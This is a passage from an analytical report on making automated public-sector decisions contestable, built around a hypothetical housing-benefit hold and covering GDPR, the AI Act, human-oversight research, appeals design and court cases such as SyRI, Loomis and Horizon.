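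The second kind is a wrong input value, which fits Ms A's case. If she proves that her income is €1,510, and the model would have released the payment with that figure, the city has to reverse the hold or admit that it does not trust its own model. To make this argument, she needs to see the recorded figure and have the city recalculate the score. Similar errors occur in lending, such as when a lender's file contains public records about another person with the same name.

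The third kind is evidence that the model cannot consider. A student accused of cheating can show earlier drafts of an essay, and a teacher will consider them even though the detection software did not. Another applicant's two income figures might differ because of a month of unpaid leave. Both figures would be correct, and rerunning the model would produce the same score, but a letter from the employer would explain the difference. An official has to read that letter and judge how much it counts, which takes time and gives an advantage to applicants who write well.

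Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three kinds. They read the right to express one's point of view as covering extra evidence, and the right to an explanation as covering recalculations and disagreement between models. The Court of Justice has not interpreted the GDPR that broadly. Its judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* clearly supports access to the recorded data, which is also the cheapest kind for the city to provide.

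### Letting people query the model

Huang and Grote, in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, also doubt that a single counterfactual is much help to someone who wants to contest a decision. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. If the bank told her that a ratio below a certain level would have been enough, she could work out that hers was already lower and notice the error. But many other changes might also have led to approval, and the bank may tell her about one of those instead. To catch such errors, Huang and Grote suggest simply asking applicants whether the recorded data are correct.

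They set a lower standard of proof than Freiesleben and his co-authors do. They require only enough evidence to trigger a review, not enough to overturn the decision. By that standard, the applicant who would have got a loan by asking for more money has a good case for review.

Counterfactuals are most useful for challenging discrimination. If an employer's model would have invited a rejected applicant to an interview had the applicant been white, that may be sufficient grounds for a challenge. But someone has to test for this, and changing one characteristic at a time may not reveal it. If a model rejects a black woman, it might also reject a white woman and a black man but accept a white man, so changing only her race or only her sex would reveal nothing. With five protected characteristics, there are 31 combinations to test, even if each has only one alternative value. A company that chooses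 which counterfactual to disclose can also choose one that doesn't reveal discrimination.

Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people query the model a limited number of times. People know their own circumstances but may not know which ones matter, so a case worker with legal and statistical knowledge would help them choose their questions. Half an hour of this help for each of the 1,500 applicants whose payments the city holds would take about 750 working hours a year.

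People could use the answers to game the system. Huang and Grote acknowledge this risk and add that privileged people are better placed to do so, which could increase inequality. Repeated queries might also let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. A strict limit on queries reduces these risks but also makes people less likely to find the evidence they need.

Even with a low limit on the number of tries, an applicant could learn roughly where the city's cutoff is. Suppose an applicant like Ms A could change the income difference and learn only whether the city would pay. By trying €180, €270, €315, €337.50 and €326.25, she could learn that the cutoff lies between €315 and about €326. A dishonest applicant could then understate their income by €300 and expect to be paid.

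The city can avoid most of this by letting people test only corrections they can support with documents, and only after a decision. Ms A needs a single query that replaces €1,150 with €1,510. Tests for discrimination take many more queries, which an equality body or auditor could run in confidence. The city should also check some applications at random, so that staying below the limit does not guarantee payment.

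### A notice to Ms A

The city could put most of this into a one-page letter. It can leave out the formula, the score and the model version as long as Ms A can get them on request. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* reports a grace period for the duty in Article 26(11) of the AI Act to tell people about the use of a high-risk system.

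Ms A's letter is easy to write because one fact decided the result. If ten facts had each raised her score a little, the city would have to list the most important ones with their recorded values and, if the model was opaque, admit that its ranking of those facts was approximate.

The left column of the table contains the full text of the notice, with details for the city to fill in shown in brackets.

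| Text of the notice | Duty or finding behind it |
|---|---|
| We have put your housing benefit for this month on hold. We have not found that you did anything wrong. | The GDPR requires plain language and information about the consequences. A score is not a finding of error. |
| A computer system compared your application with past cases and proposed the hold. An official confirmed it without opening the page that shows your income figures. | Article 86 covers the system's role, and the Court of Justice of the European Union requires the procedure "actually applied". If the city is embarrassed to send the second sentence, it should have officials open the page. |
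| You declared an income of €1,510 a month. The income register lists €1,150. | The GDPR gives her access to her data. Huang and Grote recommend confirming the record with the person directly. |
| The system treats a large difference between these figures as a sign of a possible error. If they had matched, we would have paid you. | This gives the main reason and a counterfactual, which the Court said may be sufficient. |
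| [Legal provision] allows us to hold a payment while we check your income. | Administrative law requires reasons that connect the facts with the law. |
| If €1,150 is wrong, please send us a payslip. You can also send anything else that explains the difference. | Wrong input values and overruling evidence can justify a reversal, as Freiesleben and colleagues argue. |
| [Name and telephone number] can open your file, send you the documents we used and recalculate the result with a corrected figure. | The Dutch bill would require a contact and early access to documents. Recalculation shows whether the error changed the result. |
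| We will reply within five working days of hearing from you. If we do not, we will release the payment. | This is the city's own commitment. |
| [Register office] keeps the income figure. You can ask it to correct the entry. | The GDPR gives her a right to have wrong data corrected. |
| You can object to this decision until [date] by writing to [authority]. If we reject your objection, you can go to [court]. | People must be able to challenge the decision before an independent court. |

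## Building human review and appeals that correct errors

The telephone number in Ms A's letter helps her only if the person who answers can release her money. She should not have needed it, because an official had already looked at her case, but that official confirmed the hold after 40 seconds. The city can correct a mistake when an official checks the model's proposal and again when the applicant objects.

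### When a score already counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice read this right as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. The ban exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A benefits office has no contract with applicants, and people who need the money can hardly consent freely, so the city would need a law that authorises the decisions.

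A company could easily avoid the ban if it could call its score mere advice. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. The agency told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The Court held that the score was itself a decision, because the lender relied heavily on it. Otherwise the woman could not have got an explanation from anyone, since the agency would not have owed her one and the lender did not know how the score was produced.

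As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, this result depended on the German court's factual finding that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The city's model and its officials belong to the same authority, so the city could argue that its situation is different, but it would still have to show that its officials actually make decisions. Guidelines from the EU's data-protection authorities require the human check to be more than a token gesture and to be done by someone with the authority and competence to change the result. If officials confirmed 1,490 of the 1,500 holds in under a minute each, the city would struggle to meet that standard. If they had read the files and released several hundred payments, it would have a good case. The decision log therefore provides evidence on whether Article 22 applies.

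Even if a statute authorized automated decisions, the city would owe applicants safeguards. Article 22 expressly requires three safeguards only under the contract and consent exceptions: human intervention, a chance to give one's view and a way to contest the decision. The Court held that a statute must provide at least these, along with measures to correct inaccurate data and reduce the risk of errors.

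The EU may soon amend the article. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that a European Commission proposal would move the article away from a ban with limited exceptions. In March 2026, EDRi welcomed a draft by the member states that appeared to drop this change (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the existing text continues to apply.

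### What the AI Act requires for human oversight

Article 22 determines when a person has to be involved, and Article 14 of the AI Act deals with what that person must be able to do. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider has to supply a high-risk system in such a way that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
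- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or reverse it
- stop the system safely

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The Digital Omnibus relaxed the general duty on AI literacy but not this one. Both articles apply to systems like the city's from December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows.

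The city could meet much of Article 14 by giving officials a course on automation bias and a button that releases the payment. The article requires that officials be able to reverse a result, but sets no minimum number of wrong results they must catch. It requires two people to confirm a match separately only for remote biometric identification, with exceptions for police and border authorities. The economist Johannes Walter warns in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight as a cure-all and stop worrying once someone is overseeing the system.

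### Whether people catch a system's errors

Ben Green made the best-known case against relying on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green compared 41 policies that called for such oversight with research on how people use algorithmic advice. Green concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable and let agencies and suppliers blame the official at the end of the process. Green therefore wanted agencies to present evidence that their form of oversight works, and to get democratic approval, before using a system.

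Later experiments with professionals largely support this pessimism. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (EU Joint Research Centre, 2025), 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system that either discriminated or was designed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

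This result suggests that officials may not notice bias, but it does not show whether they would notice a false income. Detecting discrimination requires comparing many files, while the two income figures in Ms A's file contradict each other on one page. A medical experiment comes closer to that situation. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists classified only 46 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82 per cent when it was right. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent when the suggestion was wrong.

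The second official may defer to the model because it gives advice, more than because it is a computer. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. Participants did not follow an algorithm's prediction more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. If this holds for the city, replacing the model with a colleague who marks suspicious files would not make the second official more careful.

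Evidence from real work is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, a technical fault caused the child-welfare software discussed earlier to display wrong scores for some calls. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The workers did not know about the fault, but they could form their own view of the risk from the caller's account and the family's records.

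A meta-analysis of 106 experiments, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), partly explains these mixed results. It found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help where people alone outperformed the AI, and to hurt where the AI alone did better. An official who compares two income figures and rings the applicant is probably better than the model at finding a clerical error, but probably not better at guessing whether a file contains a mistake from the same twenty inputs as the model.

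### Designing the official's check

The city should therefore have officials look at the documents and ask people questions, which the model cannot do. It should also keep the score from influencing officials before they have formed their own view. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports a 199-person experiment on designs that made people think for themselves, for example by having them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. Participants liked them less, however, and the city's officials may complain about them.

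In the city's version, the official would open the page with both income figures, write down whether payment should go ahead, and only then see the score. But an official who receives only held applications already knows that the model flagged each one. The city can mix in 500 applications chosen at random from the 18,500 that the model did not flag, and check them early enough that nobody is paid late. Officials could then no longer assume that every file in the queue is suspicious, and the city could estimate how many errors the model misses.

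The time officials have for each case matters as much as the order of the steps. At 40 seconds a case, they get through 1,500 holds in about 17 hours. Fifteen minutes a case is enough to read the file and make a call, but the same holds then take 375 hours. A manager who expects 60 cases an hour has in effect decided that officials won't read the files, even if the training material recommends it.

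Releasing a payment should also take no more effort than holding it. If an official can confirm a hold with one click but has to write a justification and find a supervisor to release the money, tired officials will confirm the hold. The city could ask for one sentence explaining either decision. It should promise not to penalise officials for a careful release that later proves mistaken, since nobody is likely to penalise them for a careless hold.

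*Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller et al., 2023) describes how Amsterdam uses cars with cameras to read number plates and look them up in a parking register. If the driver has not paid within five minutes, an inspector looks at four photographs to see whether the software read the plate correctly and whether the car was, say, unloading or waiting at a traffic light. An inspector who is unsure sends a colleague on a scooter to look. The system issues a fine only after this check. The city could apply the same principle to payments by having officials phone the applicant about any doubts the documents leave before stopping the money.

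Many organisations monitor how often officials overrule a system, but this rate doesn't show whether they overrule it in the right cases. Suppose the city's officials release 270 of the 450 wrongly held payments and mistakenly release 105 of the 1,050 that do contain errors. They have overruled the system in 375 cases, or 25 per cent. A team that released every fourth file without reading it would have the same rate, but would help only about 113 of the wrongly held applicants and pay out on about 262 applications with errors. A rate near zero would be a clearer warning in this example, because three in ten holds are wrong and officials would be correcting few of them.

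The city can test how well officials catch errors by adding invented applications with known mistakes to the queue. If officials catch 35 of 50, their true catch rate is probably between about 56 and 81 per cent. Staff should know that the city runs such tests, but not which files are invented. The city should repeat the test after each new model version, because officials may check less carefully as the model improves.

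### Following Ms A's appeal

Even a careful official will miss some wrong holds. Abiri wants people to have an impartial second review with published timelines, reviewers who have access to what they need, and remedies that correct both the outcome and the rule behind it.

Once Ms A has the notice, appealing should take almost no effort. She could use the page described earlier, ring the city, or ask a relative or an advice centre to file for her. Amsterdam already has something similar for parking fines. Drivers have six weeks to appeal on a website that shows them the photographs, and a private service will object for them for free.

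A person contesting a decision should not have to work out whether the problem lies with the register, the model or the official. The Amsterdam civil servants whom Alfrink and colleagues interviewed preferred to let people call the usual number and have staff sort the questions internally, rather than set up a separate contact point for "digital matters".

The reviewer must not be staff number 27 or anyone who reports to the same manager and shares the same targets. Given what the experiments found about advice, the reviewer should form a view from the documents before reading the first official's conclusion. The reviewer also needs the power to release the payment immediately, not just recommend its release.

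Ms A still has to pay her rent while the appeal runs. In many cases the city can pay the undisputed amount in the meantime, though appeals systems often treat suspending a decision as a favour to be weighed case by case. Housing benefit normally falls as income rises. Ms A declared €1,510, the higher of the two figures, so if the register were right, the city would owe her more. It could have paid her on the basis of €1,510 from the first day without risking an overpayment on the income question. For someone who declared €1,150 while the register showed €1,510, the city could pay the smaller amount due at €1,510 and hold only the rest.

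For the disputed part, a deadline works best if missing it has a consequence. In the design described earlier, the city releases the money after five working days unless it gives reasons for continuing the hold. The city will then sometimes pay people who were not entitled to the money, and will have to recover it or deduct it from later payments. The city can control that cost by employing enough reviewers, whereas Ms A can do nothing about a late decision.

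A successful appeal does not correct the register, so the reviewer should send the payslip to the register office and mark the false figure in the city's own files so that next year's score does not use it again. The reviewer should then look for other people affected by the same mistake. A short program can list every hold in which the two income figures differ only by a swap of two neighbouring digits, as in Ms A's case. The city can release these payments without waiting for anyone to complain.

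### Obstacles that Amsterdam's civil servants named

Few cities run an appeals process like this, and the camera-car study gives some reasons. Alfrink and colleagues made a film of just under two minutes about an imagined car that looks for rubbish in the streets. In the film, people feel watched, the system mistakes belongings for rubbish, and its predictions become outdated. Residents then use an explanation to understand what happened, contact the city, discuss the problem with an official and get a decision. In response, the city discards personal data before transmission, has a person check the images and updates the model.

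Between May and September 2022, the researchers showed the film to 17 Amsterdam civil servants who worked with AI and interviewed each of them, usually for 30 to 45 minutes. They sorted the answers into 13 obstacles. Several concerned residents, who may not know that an algorithm played a part, may not trust the city enough to bother, and see only their own case. Interviewees also described "reporting inequality", in which affluent neighbourhoods report more stray rubbish than poorer ones and get better service as a result. Some interviewees therefore did not want individual reports to change a system directly.

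The city also faced obstacles inside its own administration. The existing route from complaint to objection to court was slow, relied on paper mail and made people feel like offenders. One interviewee thought that when ten people complain about the same thing, the city should consider that they might be right. But the departments that carry out the work tend not to see handling disputes as their job. The software for reporting faults accepted reports from the city's own controllers but not from residents, and the city had no way to use residents' corrections to retrain a model. If a supplier ran the system, the city often had to wait for the next tender, typically three years, before it could demand changes.

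Money and staff were also short. One interviewee compared the likely workload to that of freedom-of-information requests, where officials were two years behind. The city's lawyers did call people who had appealed, to hear them out, look for another solution and offer them the chance to withdraw. This can avoid a court case, but if the city counts only appeals that end in a ruling, any errors behind withdrawn appeals will be missing from its figures, so it should record why people withdraw.

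The researchers used these accounts to build a model with five loops. In this model, residents can dispute a single decision, the development of the system or the policy behind it. The city should also study its decisions and appeals as a whole and pass what it learns back to the developers and policy-makers. Amsterdam concentrated on single decisions and on participation in development. The law required a human check before enforcement, but the researchers found that this check served legal compliance more than quality control.

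The study included no residents, and ten of the 17 interviewees came from the innovation department, so it shows how obstacles look from inside one city hall, which is not a neutral view. One interviewee who had worked on a system for assessing benefit applications, apparently Smart Check, felt that the council that advised against it had not fully understood the design, but the council's warning about discrimination later proved reasonable.

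### What decision subjects find fair

People subject to AI decisions value the chance to appeal. Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, reports an online experiment in which 267 participants judged a loan decision. The researchers varied whether the applicant got an explanation, whether a person oversaw the system and whether the applicant could appeal. Explanations made the information seem fairer and the chance to appeal made the procedure seem fairer, but human oversight had no detectable effect.

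A second, larger study in the dissertation did find that human intervention made decisions seem fairer. It mattered who the decision-maker was, what kind of model they used and where the data came from. Yurrita Semperena concludes that human involvement should mean more than having a person make the final decision. In separate interviews about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals, people described contesting a decision as working with others, such as officials and third parties who could help them. The interviews support letting a relative or an advice centre file Ms A's appeal.

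Like the earlier study of trust, these experiments measure people's impressions of a procedure, so an appeals office that answered every call kindly might score well even if it never released a payment.

### Why few appeals do not show that a system is accurate

Suppose the officials accept every flag, so the city wrongly holds 450 payments. If one in ten of these applicants appeals and every appeal succeeds, the city corrects 45 cases and leaves 405 uncorrected. Its annual report would show 45 successful appeals against 1,500 holds, which looks like an error rate of 3 per cent when the true rate is 30 per cent.

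The next table shows what happens if more people appeal, if the officials check more carefully, or both, assuming that everyone with a good case who appeals wins.

| Wrong holds released by officials | Share of the rest who appeal | Corrected on appeal | Still wrongly held |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 per cent | 45 | 405 |
| None | 30 per cent | 135 | 315 |
| 270 | 10 per cent | 18 | 162 |
| 270 | 30 per cent | 54 | 126 |

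Tripling the appeal rate helps 90 more people, but a first check that catches 60 per cent of the wrong holds helps far more, because it covers everyone, not only those who appeal.

American health insurance shows that these proportions are realistic. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, found that in 2023 private Medicare plans refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment. Patients and doctors appealed only 11.7 per cent of these refusals, and 81.7 per cent of the appeals succeeded at least in part. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the success rate does not mean that four in five of all the refusals were wrong. But the small number of appeals is hardly proof that the plans' decisions were accurate.

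The people who appeal are unrepresentative of everyone whose payments were wrongly held. If the 450 wrong holds fell equally on two groups, and 16 per cent of one group appealed but only 4 per cent of the other, 36 people in the first group would get their money and 9 in the second. Retraining the model on successful appeals would then make matters worse for the second group, because the model would learn mostly from its mistakes about the first.

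Random re-checks avoid this problem. After the 45 appeals, 1,455 holds remain unchallenged. If a reviewer re-examined 200 of them, chosen at random, and contacted the applicants, the reviewer would find about 56 to be wrong. The city could then estimate that about 28 per cent of the unchallenged holds were wrong, give or take six percentage points. It would owe those 56 people their money, and it would have to explain what it intends to do about the estimated 350 others whose holds were wrong but not in the sample.

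Group complaints help with errors that share a cause. If 60 of the wrong holds come from one faulty batch of register entries and one in ten people appeals, different reviewers handle the six appeals and each case looks like a one-off. A tenants' association that noticed the pattern could file one complaint for all 60 and ask the city to check the whole batch. The GDPR lets non-profit organisations act for people who authorise them, and allows member states to let such organisations complain without individual authorisation. The city can also accept group complaints voluntarily. The Amsterdam interviewees noted that the city's participation processes had no way for anyone to speak for an interest group.

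### Whether reviewing every case cancels the savings

Cities buy these systems partly to save staff time, and in the benefit example the city would still save most of it, although a supplier might object that 15 minutes of human attention per case defeats the purpose. Officials would need 5,000 hours a year to check all 20,000 applications by hand at 15 minutes each. Checking only the 1,500 held applications and the 500 random ones takes 500 hours. Re-examining 200 unchallenged holds at half an hour each adds 100 hours, and 100 appeals at an hour each add another 100. The total is 700 hours, or 14 per cent of the time needed to check every application by hand.

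The objection is stronger if the city never checked every application. If it used to check 1,500 chosen at random, the model saves no time. Its only benefit is finding more errors with the same effort, and the city should judge it by that. The objection is also strong where a system makes very many decisions with little at stake. Several of the civil servants in Amsterdam thought that talking to everyone who disputes a result would take too much work. For a parking fine, software could cancel the fine at once when a driver uploads a valid ticket, and staff could handle the cases that need judgement.

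For housing benefit, a proper check takes modest additional staff time. Raising the time per hold from 40 seconds to 15 minutes adds about 358 hours a year. If officials then release 270 wrongly held payments, that is about 80 minutes of staff time for each person who gets their rent money on time. Without the check, some of the time the city appears to save is work it has passed on to applicants. If each of the 450 spends three hours finding payslips and waiting on the telephone, together they do 1,350 hours of unpaid work. Robodebt shifted work in the same way when it left recipients to disprove their debts.

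The 60 per cent detection rate in this calculation is an assumption, and the radiologists in the mammography study fell short of it when the advice was wrong. The city can measure its own rate with invented applications before it signs a contract, much as Green proposed. If officials catch only 10 or 20 per cent of the mistakes even with enough time, their check cannot justify stopping payments before investigating. The city could still use the score to decide whom to phone, and keep paying everyone in the meantime.

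## Giving courts evidence they can test

If the city rejects Ms A's objection, she can go to court. The judge then has to check the city's account of the facts, the score, the official's review and the legal basis. If Ms A argues that the model is unreliable, the judge also has to find out how often it is wrong.

The city must therefore be able to produce evidence that Ms A can try to disprove. She cannot test a manager's statement that the model is accurate. If the city hands over figures showing that 450 of 1,500 holds were wrong, and the files behind those figures, her expert can check the count. Courts have differed on how much an authority must hand over, and on who loses when it hands over too little.

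### What the AERIUS rulings require

AERIUS is a program that Dutch authorities use to calculate how much nitrogen a project, such as a livestock farm, would deposit on protected nature areas. The result can determine whether the project gets a permit. An environmental group that opposes the permit can hardly dispute the result without knowing how the program calculated it.

In May 2017, the Council of State, the highest court for most Dutch administrative disputes, held that the authority must disclose the choices it made and the data and assumptions it used, and must do so fully, promptly and on its own initiative. People can't ask about a specific assumption if they don't know it is built into the program, and an answer is of little use after the deadline for appeal.

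Verboeket and van den Brink trace this duty to two older principles, which require authorities to prepare decisions with care and give reasons for them. The court also wanted equality of arms, which means both sides get a fair chance to present their case. If only the authority understands the calculation, the court has to rely on one party's account of it.

A second ruling, in July 2018, made the duty more manageable by treating two kinds of data differently. The duty to disclose applies in particular to case-specific inputs, which a user enters for one decision. The authority may leave some of these out if the decision makes clear what choices it made about them. Standard inputs are the program's general dataset, which is the same for every case. The authority doesn't have to publish the whole dataset with each decision, but it must provide any data that someone needs to support an appeal.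 That person should specify the data as precisely as possible.

In the benefit example, the two income figures are specific to Ms A's case, so the city would have to disclose them without being asked. The thousands of past applications behind the model are more like standard inputs. Ms A could ask for figures, with names removed, on earlier applicants whose two incomes differed, to find out how often such a difference meant an error. The comparison with AERIUS isn't perfect, because an expert can repeat a fixed formula's calculation using the formula and its data, but would need the trained model as well as the data to repeat Ms A's score.

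The Dutch Supreme Court said in August 2018 that electronically recorded data relevant to a case are part of the case documents. The authority must give them to the other party and the court, and may keep them confidential only for compelling reasons. It has no such reasons if the law on open government requires their publication.

Someone in Ms A's position would go to a Dutch administrative court, which can examine the general rule behind a decision only as part of the individual case. An organisation that wants to stop an entire system has to sue in a civil court, as several did over SyRI.

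### Why the Dutch state lost the SyRI case

SyRI, short for "system risk indication", was a legal instrument for detecting fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. At the request of municipalities, benefit agencies and other public bodies, the minister of social affairs linked their files and looked for people who seemed worth investigating. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property and housing. The Hague District Court (2020) found it hard to imagine any personal data that would not qualify. The minister could keep a report on a selected person for up to two years, and pass it to the police on request, without having to tell that person.

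The state withheld the risk model, its indicators and the data used in each project because it feared that people would adjust their behaviour. It told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing files for discrepancies. It also outlined the scoring: each indicator carried points, less probable indicators carried more, and only a total above a cut-off could lead to a report. But it gave the court no way to check any of this.

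Suppose a sharp rise in someone's bank balance added 5 points to their score, owning several garages added 4, and the cut-off for suspicion was 8. A person with both would score 9 and come under suspicion. If the garages belonged to a neighbour with the same name, the correct score would be 5. Without knowing the points and the cut-off, neither this person nor a judge could tell that the garages had raised the score above the cut-off.

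The court agreed with the state that welfare fraud was serious enough to justify a system of this kind, and it did not consider risk profiles unlawful in themselves. But article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, requires a fair balance between a measure's aim and its intrusion into people's lives. The court held that the SyRI legislation was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" to meet this requirement.

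The court gave several reasons. The state had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, so the system might link poverty or a migration background with fraud, and the court could not tell whether the state had dealt with that risk. The government inspectorate that validated the model also analysed the data and could take part in projects. Staff removed false hits by hand, but the state did not reveal how they made the final selection. No independent body reviewed a project before it started. The advisory group that looked at requests consisted of organisations with an interest in catching fraud, and its advice was not binding.

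The state lost because it left the court unable to determine whether SyRI discriminated or whether its reports were wrong. The judgment leaves some room for secret models, since the court wrote that further legal safeguards might compensate for a lack of insight into them. A thorough review by an independent body before each project would be an obvious safeguard of this kind.

### A secret risk score in Wisconsin

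In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider scores from a secret model at sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, which rated Loomis a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis could not find out how COMPAS calculated the scores because the company that developed it treated the weights of the factors as a trade secret.

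The Wisconsin court rejected the argument that this violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the scores, and the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But the court required future reports with such scores to carry a written warning about their limits, including the secrecy.

Access of this kind would have helped Ms A by showing her the false €1,150 figure. But she could not have proved that it caused the hold, and nobody could have examined whether the model treated groups differently. Judges who are given a warning know to be cautious, but not how far the score might be wrong.

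American courts have not always accepted such secrecy. Katyal's *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* describes a woman in West Virginia with severe developmental disabilities whose public health funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor began using a proprietary algorithm. The reduced amount was too little for her to stay in her family home. A federal court found an unacceptable risk of arbitrary and mistaken cuts because the contractor did not disclose the algorithm's factors or explain individual results. One difference from *Loomis* is that the Wisconsin judge could give the score little weight, whereas the West Virginia algorithm seems to have largely determined the amount of funding.

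### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In Britain, courts trusted a computer system that was producing false accounts. From 1999, the Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the people who ran the branch. By 2015, it had prosecuted about 700 of them, mostly for theft or false accounting. Many went to prison or lost their homes.

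Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement, partly because it was cumbersome for ordinary records. Courts then presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Branch managers could rarely produce such evidence, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of known faults.

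In 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose serious problems with Horizon, and had in effect made the defendants prove that no money was missing. In 2024, Parliament overturned hundreds more convictions by statute. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on how criminal courts should treat evidence produced by software.

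The presumption can mislead courts even when a system rarely fails. Suppose 10,000 branches use the software, people steal at 20 of them, and faults create a false shortfall at another 30. The software is right about 99.7 per cent of the branches, but 30 of the 50 shortfalls are false. Courts see only the branches with a shortfall, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a defendant's shortfall is real. Similarly, the city's model wrongly flags only 2.25 per cent of all 20,000 applications, but these errors make up 30 per cent of its flags.

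A better rule would separate routine records from disputed ones. Few people need proof that a computer stamped the correct date on an email. But if someone gives a specific reason to doubt a result, the party that controls the system should have to produce its fault reports and show that the system worked in that case.

### The stalled American rule on AI evidence

The proposed American Rule 707 would require whoever relies on machine-generated evidence to show that it is reliable. Under the existing Rule 702, expert witnesses in federal courts must show that their methods are reliable, including any AI they used. But the rule does not clearly apply when someone presents an AI result without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a witness who only pressed the button on a face-recognition system and does not know how it works. According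 to the abstract reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), the legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin points out that no evidence rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

Under the revised draft of Rule 707, a party offering an AI result would have to show that the result would help the judge or jury, that it rests on sufficient data, and that it came from a reliable method, reliably applied. The party would normally need an expert to show this, though in exceptional cases a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

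The committee's draft note suggests what judges should look at:

- whether the training data represent the people in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce the result
- whether independent evaluators have tested it, and whether they and the opposing party have access
- whether the opposing party has learned enough about how and why it works

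According to the note, courts will probably reject a system's result as evidence in most cases if nobody can explain how the system reached it. The party offering the evidence can still persuade the court to accept it by having an expert show how developers trained the system and that its error rate is low. By that standard, the city would have trouble presenting a score above 0.60 as proof of an error, because three in ten such scores are false alarms. It could more easily defend the score as a reason to ask Ms A a question.

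The committee published an earlier draft in August 2025 and received more than 70 written comments. Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, so the revised version refers to artificial intelligence instead. Some saw no existing problem that required a rule, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others replied that AI evidence was already appearing without experts, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026, the committee decided not to put the revised text out for comment, and in June its parent committee sent the matter back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

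The committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed at all, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if they revive it, the rule could not take effect for more than three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Ontario may act sooner. Its Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and expected to have the text ready in November 2026, according to Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026).

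Rule 707 would apply to evidence at trial. American judges usually review an agency's decision on the agency's own record, so the rule would not cover most disputes over benefits. The questions in the draft note would still help any judge who has to assess a model.

### Choosing how a court gets access

A court can examine a model without making it public, as the ruling on trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* shows. The table compares five ways of giving access.

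| Form of access | What it can prove | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | What the rules are, with anyone free to look for faults that the parties missed | Some applicants may exploit the rules, and the supplier loses its trade secrets |
| Protective order, which lets the other side's expert see material in confidence | Whether the authority's account survives a hostile examination | The applicant needs an expert, and the public learns little |
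| Inspection by the judge alone | That a document exists and says what the authority claims | The applicant can't answer it, and the judge may not understand it |
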